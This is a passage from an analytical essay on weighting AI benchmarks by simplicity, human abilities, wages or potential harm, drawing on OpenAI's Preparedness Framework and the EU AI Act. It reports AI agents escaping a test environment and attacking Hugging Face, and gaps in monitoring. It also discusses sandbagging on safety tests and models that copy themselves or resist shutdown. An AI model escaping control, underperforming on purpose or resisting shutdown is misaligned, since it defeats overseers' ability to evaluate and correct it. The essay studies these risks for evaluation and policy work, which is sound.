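The second rule has a simple mathematical version. Suppose many systems take two tests, and an evaluator standardizes the results so that both tests have the same average and spread. One total gives the tests weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another reverses them. If the tests have a correlation of r across the systems, the correlation between the two totals is:

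(0.32 + 0.68r) / (0.68 + 0.32r)

The numerator is the covariance of the totals. The two tests each contribute 0.8 × 0.2, for a total of 0.32, and the correlation r between them contributes (0.8² + 0.2²) × r, or 0.68r. The denominator is the variance of either total. The last column of the table assumes that scores are normally distributed.

| Correlation between the tests | Correlation between the totals | Pairs of systems that the totals rank in opposite orders |
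|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 24% |
| 0 | 0.47 | 34% |

When the tests are closely related, even opposite weightings give similar rankings, and using more tests usually makes the rankings more similar. For example, if ten tests all have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the total with the first five weighted triple has a correlation of 0.96 with the total with the last five weighted triple.

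However, similar rankings don't guarantee similar scores, which matters to anyone who claims that a system has passed a threshold. The correlation also depends on which tests and systems are compared.

### A general factor across AI models

If scores on different tests rise together, a single factor can explain much of the variation among systems, as g does among people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports such a factor in 591 models from a public leaderboard. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five main tests. Two other recent analyses also found a dominant factor.

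| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variation that the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, g typically explains 40 to 50% of the variation in mental test scores, and the average correlation between tests is 0.45 to 0.50. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 in models. They point out that models don't get tired, which makes their results more consistent, and that none of the 12 tests involved spatial ability. But even the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales have an average correlation of only 0.55 to 0.60 in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four abilities from CHC theory beneath the general factor, but found only one,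 a mixture of knowledge and reading.

Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their strong general factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. But when they gave a small group of models a set of visual puzzles, the results had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. A general factor in mostly text-based tests is therefore little help in deciding how much weight to give vision.

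Krakauer's data suggest that the factor has weakened. On four tests, the average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven models from the next six months, and 0.43 among four later models. At 0.43, the opposite weightings above would order nearly a quarter of all pairs differently. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization, as some developers began to focus on long chains of reasoning or on coding. The samples are tiny, and a statistical test didn't confirm a second factor. The four tests had also become easier for the models, which left less variation to correlate.

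Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the five main tests, finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and takes this as evidence of trade-offs, such as knowledge against coding. But the negative correlations mostly result from the arithmetic. When five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

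### What the factor could reflect

The general factor may reflect a model's size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. In its data, size accounts for 47% of the variation in the factor, and controlling for size lowers the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

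That is a large drop, but it leaves the correlation about as high as it is in people. The thesis also reports that, in a model that includes size, the dominant factor splits into smaller ones that explain 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But the factor split almost the same way when the analysis left size out and only rescaled the scores to stretch differences near the top and bottom. Size is clearly important, but the evidence doesn't show that the general factor is an illusion.

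Release date matters too, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed a steady upward trend over time, the share of variation that the general factor explains fell from 90% to 77%. Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and their developers try to improve results on the same well-known tests.

Even a factor that survived all these corrections might not be a single ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could be correlated because they draw on overlapping sets of small skills. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 skills, which gives them a correlation of about 0.5 even though no general ability exists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out more generally that factor analysis can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out other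 explanations.

A realist might still take the weights from the factor, giving more weight to tests that are more closely related to it. In Krakauer's five-test set, this would be almost the same as the plain average. When Krakauer used six tests, however, the coding test's contribution fell to less than half that of the knowledge tests. The weights would therefore depend on which tests someone had chosen.

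Whether the weights matter in practice depends less on what causes the correlation than on whether it will last. If it comes from developers using the same methods, it could disappear when they stop. Physicists had a theory that explained why their thermometers agreed. Nobody has a comparable theory of the general factor in AI.

### Intelligence as a cluster of abilities

Reynolds takes a position between the two views, describing general intelligence as a "homeostatic property cluster". Philosophers of science use this idea to explain biological species. Members of a species share many traits because reproduction and common ancestry keep the traits together, but individuals vary and the boundaries between species are fuzzy. Similarly, a person's reasoning, memory and perception support one another. When stress weakens working memory, for example, a person can direct attention more carefully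 or rely more on long-term knowledge. Experiments could reveal such mechanisms, so intelligence would be partly something we discover, though not a single quantity.

On this account, an ability should get more weight if the rest of the cluster depends on it. Other abilities might build on it, get worse when it weakens, or become more stable when it improves. Until someone measures these effects in AI systems, the account's only weights are those Reynolds drew from human data and judgment.

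Using Reynolds's weights instead of equal ones would have little effect on rankings. If the ten abilities varied equally across systems and were uncorrelated, the two sets of totals would still correlate at 0.96. If the abilities correlated with one another at 0.5, as in the earlier example, the totals would correlate at above 0.99.

Reynolds's demand for stability could make more difference. A system might score 70% on reasoning today but 30% on similar problems tomorrow, and a single round of testing would miss this. One proposed index compares a system's ten scores before and after a disturbance, such as a delay or the loss of a tool. It adds 1 to the correlation between the two sets of scores and divides by 2, so an unchanged profile gets 1 and an unrelated one gets 0.5. But a system whose scores all halved would also get 1, because the correlation ignores the overall level. Reynolds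 adds separate measures of how well a system retains what it has learned and corrects its mistakes.

The general factor across models is only weak evidence for the cluster account, because it comes from comparing different systems, while Reynolds's mechanisms operate within a single one. The account also still requires some value judgments. An octopus, for example, may have its own stable cluster of abilities for hunting and camouflage. Experiments could show that different clusters exist, but people would still have to decide which ones count as intelligence and how to compare them.

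### AGI as a contested concept

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI, like intelligence, is a thick concept. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, and so treats other work as less important. Another proposed test is whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether a machine could enter an average American home and make coffee, which requires a body. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see no reason why such tasks would be harder to test.

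*Levels of AGI* set out to provide a common language for comparing systems, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that even this modest aim led to value judgments, such as including tasks that people value for more than economic reasons. They object to companies presenting such judgments as technical matters and making them on everyone's behalf, though they don't regard the judgments themselves as mistakes. They want the public to take part in making them.

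*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People use these words to praise as well as describe, so more evidence doesn't end disputes over them. The article considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human mental abilities or on efficient learning, and the result was unclear under economic definitions.

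Newer models might meet more of these definitions, and a system that met all of them would make the dispute less important. Until then, the article recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who can revise it. It calls a public institution's ability to challenge and revise outside definitions "definitional sovereignty." A single author chose and scored the definitions, so the scoring needs independent testing, but the questions are useful anyway. In OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft, for instance, the two companies wrote the definition of AGI and both had money at stake. The independent panel they added in 2025 changed who would certify a claim but gave the public no say in the definition.

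It makes sense for the public to decide on a definition when it has legal consequences, because citizens have to live with them. But a vote can't establish whether two abilities are correlated or whether a model can remember last week's conversation. Many rules also don't need a definition of AGI. A law that extends unemployment benefits could take effect when layoffs reach a certain number, whether or not the systems that replaced the workers count as AGI.

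## Weighting tasks by the harm they could cause

A law meant to prevent disasters needs an estimate of how much harm a system could do, and it too can work without a definition of AGI. This leads to weighting tasks by the harm they could cause, regardless of how simple they are to describe or what people earn by doing them.

### Expected harm

Consider every harmful thing that people or machines might try to do in a year. Each contributes the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a success does. If a new AI system changes only the chance of success, the harm it adds is:

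added harm = Σ attempts(t) × severity(t) × added chance of success(t)

The added chance for task t is the success rate with the system minus the rate without it. The score uses the usual formula, with attempts × severity as the weight and the added chance as the performance. A system that only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine scores zero. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because the result is an amount of harm, such as deaths or dollars per year. Rescaling them would keep the ranking but hide whether even the most harmful system was nearly harmless.

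An AI system can also attempt harmful things itself, so the number of attempts depends partly on how it tends to behave. Burnell and colleagues call such tendencies propensities and leave them out of their ten-part profile, though they consider them important for deciding whether to deploy a system. Two systems with the same abilities could pose very different dangers if one ignored the limits its operators set.

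The formula needs a correction when a higher chance of success leads more people to try. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack with a 1% chance of success. A new system raises the chance to 3% and leads ten more groups to try. Expected successes rise from 0.1 to 0.6 a year, an increase of 0.5. With the old number of attempts, the formula gives an increase of only 0.2 because it leaves out the new groups. With the new number, it gives 0.4 because it counts only two percentage points for each new group instead of the full three.

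In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Two systems, A and B, can each help with three tasks.

| Task | Attempts per year | Harm per success | Success without AI | Success with A | Success with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a contract | 1,000,000 | $0 | 80% | 95% | 85% |
| Break into a hospital network | 1,000 | $10 million | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Start a pandemic | 1 | $10 trillion | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

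With equal weights, A has the higher average success rate, 32% to 30%. It leads to ten more break-ins a year, which do $100 million of harm. B leads to 40 more break-ins, which do $400 million of harm, and it also raises the chance of a pandemic, which adds $1 billion of expected harm. B is therefore 14 times as dangerous as A despite its lower average. Most of B's added harm comes from a change of 0.01 percentage points in one success rate, which moves the average by about 0.003 points.

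A task can also reduce the total harm. If hospitals used B to repair their networks before attackers found the flaws, break-ins might become rarer than they were without AI.

### Why safety rules use thresholds

If a definition of AGI requires every ability, whether a system qualifies depends on its lowest score. A safety rule has to be based on the system's highest score on any dangerous task, because one such ability is enough to cause a disaster. That ability is easy to miss in an average. If a system goes from 0% to 100% on one of 100 equally weighted tasks, its average rises by one point, whether the task is making bioweapons or identifying birds.

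Developers can also use thresholds on single abilities to choose safeguards. A model that can help someone make a pathogen needs filters on biology questions, while one that can break out of a test environment needs stronger isolation. A developer couldn't tell from an overall danger score which of these to build. Setting a threshold also takes less guesswork than using the formula, because a developer doesn't need to know how many people would misuse an ability to decide that it is too dangerous to release without safeguards.

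The disadvantage is that thresholds ignore harm just below them. Suppose the limit is $1 billion of expected harm in each category. A system that adds $0.9 billion in each of three categories passes, while one that adds $1.1 billion in a single category fails, even though the first adds more than twice as much expected harm.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to a whole attack or to its parts. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so the whole attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A system that makes one step certain raises this to 1 in 1,000, while a system that brings every step to 50% raises it to 1 in 16. The average success rate per step is 32.5% in the first case and 50% in the second, but the attack is about 60 times as likely to succeed in the second. Testing skills separately can therefore miss most of the danger unless the whole sequence is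 tested too.

### Dangerous systems that might not be AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues, who define AGI by the abilities of a well-educated adult, also describe several types of AI that could arrive before or after it. Four of them matter most here:

| Type | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Design and carry out complex cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
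| Self-sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence |
| Recursive AI | Carry out all the work of AI research and development and create much more advanced systems without human input |

Pandemic AI could come before a system that scores 100% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use. A system could be an expert in virology but lose all 20 points for hearing and speed because it can't hear or react quickly. A system could also score 100% without being able to engineer a virus, attack a power grid or design a better language model, because most well-educated adults couldn't do any of these things.

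Self-sustaining AI is a less clear case. Well-educated adults generally support themselves, so a system that matched them might be able to pay for the computers it ran on. But a much narrower program might do so too, if it was good at making money online and copying itself. Computer worms already spread without anyone's help, although they don't earn money.

The four types differ in how directly they threaten people. A pandemic AI could harm people itself, whereas recursive AI is dangerous mainly because of the systems it could build. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it could lead to superintelligence.

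### How a company chooses what to test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how a developer puts risk weighting into practice. OpenAI based its criteria partly on a similar framework from Meta, and says that its reports on model capabilities parallel those in Anthropic's policy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks an ability closely if the risk meets five criteria:

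- **Plausible:** Someone can identify a way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** Tests can follow how close models are to causing it.
- **Severe:** The harm would reach the level in the definition.
- **Net new:** People couldn't do the same thing, on the same scale or at the same cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it from following.

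Most of these correspond to parts of the formula, with "severe" matching severity and "net new" matching the added chance of success. "Measurable" does not, because a threat is no less dangerous when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI puts some threats of this kind in a separate category for research. That category includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, which resembles self-sustaining AI, and its ability to undermine its safeguards.

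Three areas meet all the criteria, and each has two thresholds:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
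| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. One that reaches High in self-improvement needs stronger security around it. A model that reaches Critical in any area needs safeguards while it is still in development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified those safeguards. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which top management can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

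This requires judgment about words like "many" and "well-protected", but no estimate of how many people will attempt an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if the attack wasn't Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought that Critical might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of the operating system. Both readings fit the wording, which mentions flaws "of all severity levels".

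A few weeks later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the attack. The company said it was pausing any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. A safety test should work this way, assuming that a model has an ability until there is good evidence that it doesn't, whereas an ordinary benchmark gives a model credit only for what it demonstrates. By September 1 OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* says that Astra is the first of the company's models to meet the Critical threshold.

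Under the restrictions, the computing power that OpenAI gave to Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59.2% in the week after August 7, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. A threshold on one model can therefore redirect research without slowing it much. That is an improvement if the other models are less dangerous, so the rule depends on how accurately the tests sort models into levels.

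### AI research as a weighted task

OpenAI used to treat self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy. In 2025 it made self-improvement one of its three tracked areas, because if AI abilities accelerated rapidly and in ways that were hard to follow, the effects could be severe and difficult to predict. A task like writing better training code gets its weight from the other dangers it could bring closer and from how little time people would have to prepare for them, since the task doesn't hurt anyone directly.

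OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a step from one generation of models to the next that takes four weeks, one fifth of the time in 2024, which implies about 20 weeks at the old pace. If a new safeguard took ten weeks to build and test, it would be ready before the next generation at the old pace, but two more generations would arrive first at the new one.

The weight could also have the opposite sign for some research. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. In November it reported that contributions to safety and alignment, measured in weeks of work, had grown by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any area it tracked. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI linked this growth to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging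 Face attack, so the growth is little evidence that automation by itself favors safety.

Standard benchmarks are a weak guide to how much AI speeds up its own development. METR (2026) notes that most tests of AI research either have no human results for comparison or compare models only with people who had 8 or 40 hours to work on the problems. The problems are also often simpler than those at leading labs, so an agent could solve textbook problems without being able to improve a system that experts have already optimized.

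OpenAI has started measuring the real work instead. In September it sorted its researchers' use of AI agents into six phases from a list by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Writing code made up the largest share of agent output in January. By August, technical help and monitoring had grown notably, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. These shares weight tasks by how much agents are used for them, which is easy to count but is a poor guide to how much each phase limits progress.

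The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents finish tasks without human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Delegating easier tasks of the same length would raise the rate even if the agents hadn't improved, while delegating harder ones would make the figures understate the improvement.

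The results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The average of the two is 52%, which doesn't describe either kind of work and may not predict the pace of research. OpenAI points out that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole process, and that the hardest parts to automate will become the bottlenecks.

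Suppose agents do 80% of research work ten times as fast as people, and people do the rest at the old speed. The work then takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.6. Even if the agents did their share instantly, the speedup would be only 5, the pace in the Critical threshold. Improving agents at work they already do well would hardly help, so a good weighting for this question should favor tasks that still depend on people. The calculation assumes that the mix of work stays the same and leaves out computing power, which OpenAI expects to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

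### Guesses, rare disasters and missing threats

People have to guess many of the inputs to a risk weight, so it is less precise than its formula makes it look. In the example with systems A and B, suppose someone attempts to start a pandemic once a century instead of once a year. B's pandemic term falls from $1 billion to $10 million, and B is about 4 times as dangerous as A instead of 14 times. If there is one attempt a year but a pandemic would cost $100 trillion, B is at least 101 times as dangerous. The errors also multiply, so if the estimates of attempts, severity and added chance of success could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the result could be a thousand times too high or too low.

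Experience corrects such guesses slowly when the event is rare. A disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.5% chance of not happening in 50 years. If the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years is still 95%. Fifty years without a disaster would therefore do almost nothing to show which estimate was right, although the higher one implies ten times as much expected harm.

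A very large severity can also dominate the sum. If an evaluator adds a speculative threat that could kill everyone and rates it a million times as severe as any other, the ranking will depend almost entirely on that threat, even if its probability is tiny and poorly understood. Thresholds avoid this because every threat above the level of severe harm qualifies for attention, however severe the others are. The drawback is that OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't distinguish thousands of deaths from billions, although its Critical level is meant for threats of a new and more serious kind.

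The criteria leave out some large harms. If an AI system's bad financial advice cost a billion people an average of $500 each, the total loss would be $500 billion, enough to count as severe under OpenAI's definition. But the losses would build up gradually and people might be able to stop them, so the risk might not meet the criterion of being instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI says it handles many other harms outside the framework. A narrow list makes it easier to concentrate on the worst harms, but a model that passes every test in the framework is not necessarily safe.

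A threat that nobody has listed gets a weight of zero, but OpenAI had described something close to the Hugging Face attack more than a year before it happened. In its 2025 framework, the company warned that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods could get around isolated environments and monitoring. Part of the trouble was that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since widened the monitoring, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, and says it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

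Models can also defeat a risk-weighted test by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a bigger problem for safety tests than for most others, because developers usually want a model to look capable but may want it to look harmless on a safety test. A model might also hide an ability without the developer intending it. OpenAI's answer is to find test methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do.

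### Can general scores or computing power predict danger?

A separate list of threats would be unnecessary if every dangerous ability rose in step with general ability. There is some reason to expect a connection. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found strong correlations between various AI abilities and the computing power used in training. Writing software and breaking into it also require many of the same skills, and OpenAI saw Astra improve at both at the same time.

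But general scores can correlate strongly with dangerous abilities and still be too unreliable for a safety decision. Suppose general scores and skill at some attack are both normally distributed across models, with a correlation of 0.8, and the 10% of models most skilled at the attack are dangerous. If a regulator restricts the 10% with the highest general scores, it will catch only about 56% of the dangerous models. To catch 95%, it would have to restrict the top 38%, most of which would be harmless. The regulator could use such a score to choose which models to test more closely, but not to decide which ones are dangerous.

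Evidence from current models also shows that a model can reach OpenAI's highest risk level for cyberattacks without leading on general tests. The Michael Dukakis Institute, a nonprofit, reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scored 57.2% and Fable scored 65.0%. Yet Astra was strong enough at cyberattacks to reach that risk level. This doesn't show that Astra is the more dangerous of the two, because OpenAI applied its own threshold to its own model and Fable might meet it too.

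General scores are no better at predicting the absolute level of research ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared two estimates of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. One extrapolated from a general index of AI ability to METR's time horizon, and the other came from data on real research inside AI companies. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of this gap may exist because researchers' requests are messier than test questions and the companies may define success more strictly. The index could still rank models correctly. But if Naam's comparison is right, anyone who used the index to estimate when AI could take over a research project would get a date that was far too early.

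The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses both generality and computing power to decide which models need extra scrutiny. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. If training such a model took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses a systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the limit on other grounds, such as their number of users. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

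Used this way, computing power triggers further tests rather than measuring danger. This is sensible because developers know roughly how much computing power they will need before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists.

The limit will become less accurate as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ calculations would need only 10²⁴ a little over three years later, and the presumption would no longer apply to it. The amount of training also doesn't show what a model can do with extra tools or more computing time per answer. The requirement of generality could exclude a model that only designs viruses, though it might be more dangerous than any chatbot. A rule based on breadth suits the risk that a general system will do something unexpected, but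 narrow systems with one very dangerous ability need a separate rule.

### Four weightings and four safety questions

People who ask whether an AI system is safe may be asking several different questions. The table compares how well a score based on each weighting would answer four of them.

| Question | Simplicity | Human abilities | Wages | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it carry out a known threat? | Very poorly | Indirectly | Indirectly | Best |
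| Could it cause harm in ways nobody has listed? | Poorly | Somewhat | Somewhat | Poorly |
| Could it speed up AI research? | Very poorly | Indirectly | Only with separate results for AI researchers | Well, if AI research is on the list |
| Will it cope in unfamiliar settings? | Well in principle, less so in practice | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |

Risk weighting is easy to justify for known threats. Simplicity weighting would give a realistic environment for engineering a virus even less weight than chess. A profile of human abilities might show that a system is good at reasoning and biology, but not whether it can complete every step of an attack. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that, for ordinary uses, tests of mental faculties can't replace tests of the whole task a system will perform. Weighting tasks by wages would also give little weight to making pathogens, because few people are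 paid to do it. Tests of paid computer security work would come closer to measuring dangerous abilities, since defenders and attackers look for the same flaws.

Threats that nobody has listed are harder for every weighting to cover. Only the simplicity weighting includes every computable attack, but it gives these attacks so little weight that success at all of them would hardly change a system's score. Tests of many human abilities or many kinds of paid work are more useful, because a new attack will probably require planning, persuasion or programming, and these tests can show when a system improves at these. Evaluators can't identify the attack from the scores, but a sudden rise across all the tests is a good reason to look for threats they hadn't considered and to give the system less access until they have done so.

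A score that weights tasks by wages would barely rise as AI systems got better at AI research. Even if 10,000 researchers at leading labs each earned $1 million a year, their combined pay would be $10 billion, less than 0.1% of US wages, so a system that automated all their work would gain less than a tenth of a point out of 100. Weighting by harm can make AI research one of the few tasks that count most, because the weight depends on what the research could lead to rather than what employers pay for it. Evaluators would then need to measure each stage of the research in detail, since a system that writes excellent code may still be unable to choose a good experiment.

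An AI system that escapes its developer's control, or that people use in a crisis, may face situations unlike anything in its training. A list of known threats does little to test how it would handle them, and neither do most tests of paid work, which come with clear instructions. The simplicity weighting is more relevant because it gives credit for learning in new environments, but one simplified test based on it failed to separate people from a basic learning algorithm. ARC Prize's games come closer, though nothing in them works against the player and mistakes have no consequences outside the game. To learn how a system would behave in unfamiliar, dangerous situations, evaluators would have to build realistic ones it has never seen and observe both what it tries to do and whether it succeeds.
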